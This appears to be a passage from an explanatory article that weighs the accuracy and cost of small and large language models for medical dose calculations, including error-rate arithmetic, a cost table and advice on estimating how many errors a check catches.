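These scores may be too high, because the program that calculated them also supplied the reward during training, and no person checked the citations. Good citations also don't guarantee a right answer. The 8B model's answers had an average word overlap of only 0.65 with the stored answers, where 1 is a perfect match. A reviewer who confirmed that every cited cell was real could still miss a relevant row that the model left out.

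The list of inputs is probably the most useful part of a medical calculation to review. A doctor who saw "high cholesterol: no" next to a prescription for atorvastatin could correct the entry without redoing any arithmetic. Testing a program in advance on unusual cases is a better way to catch faults in the code, because someone who sees one plausible dose at a time has little reason to suspect them.

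### A thousand calculations a day

Suppose a company needs 1,000 calculations a day and its model gets 98% of them right. The model will make 20 errors a day. A check that catches 80% of errors will find 16 and miss 4 each day, or nearly 1,500 a year.

Whether the check is worth paying for depends on what an error costs. The check prevents 16 errors per 1,000 calculations, so it pays for itself if:

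cost of one check < 0.016 × cost of one error

If an error costs $10 to fix, the company should pay no more than 16 cents per check, which rules out using a person but not a second model. If a person takes two minutes per check and costs $60 an hour, each check costs $2 and is worthwhile only if an error costs more than $125.

The choice between a small and a large model works the same way. Suppose that the small model is 95% accurate and makes 50 errors a day. The medical study by Nananukul and Kejriwal gives an idea of prices. GPT-5.6 Luna cost about $3 per 1,000 questions and DeepSeek V4 Flash about $0.30. With those prices, and a check that costs 10 cents and catches 80% of either model's errors, the total daily costs would be:

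| Cost of an error | Small model | Large model | Small model with check | Large model with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $2.80 | $4.00 | $100.80 | $103.20 |
| $1 | $50.30 | $23.00 | $110.30 | $107.00 |
| $10 | $500.30 | $203.00 | $200.30 | $143.00 |
| $100 | $5,000.30 | $2,003.00 | $1,100.30 | $503.00 |

The small model is the cheapest choice only if errors cost almost nothing. The large model is better value once an error costs more than 9 cents without a check, or 45 cents with one. It costs ten times as much to run, but that is only $2.70 a day, which a few prevented errors can repay. Longer documents would raise the running costs of both models, and so raise these thresholds.

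A small model makes more sense if it can be made as accurate as the large one for the same job. With programs for the 55 medical calculators, Qwen3 8B scored 86.7%. In Krohn-Grimberghe's test, GLM-4.7 scored 85.5% with the formulas in its prompt, and Zhong and colleagues cite a score of 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with code. The setups differ too much to rank the three, but the 8B model was clearly competitive. A much larger model had to write the programs, though only once, and nobody has tested the method on calculators outside the original 55.

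Hospitals may also be unable to use the large model because patient records can't leave the building. They would then have to choose between the small model with a check and having staff do the calculations. At 87% accuracy, the small model would make about 130 errors in 1,000 calculations, and a check that caught 80% of them would still miss 26.

The result is only as accurate as the two percentages used to calculate it. The 98% should come from the company's own problems, marked as strictly as the work requires. Even 300 of them solved without an error would still be consistent with an error rate of 1%, by the rule of three. The 80% is harder to know. A company can estimate it by adding known errors to the work and counting how many the check finds, provided that they include wrong formulas and missed conditions as well as arithmetic errors, since a check that catches every arithmetic error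 could still miss every wrong formula.
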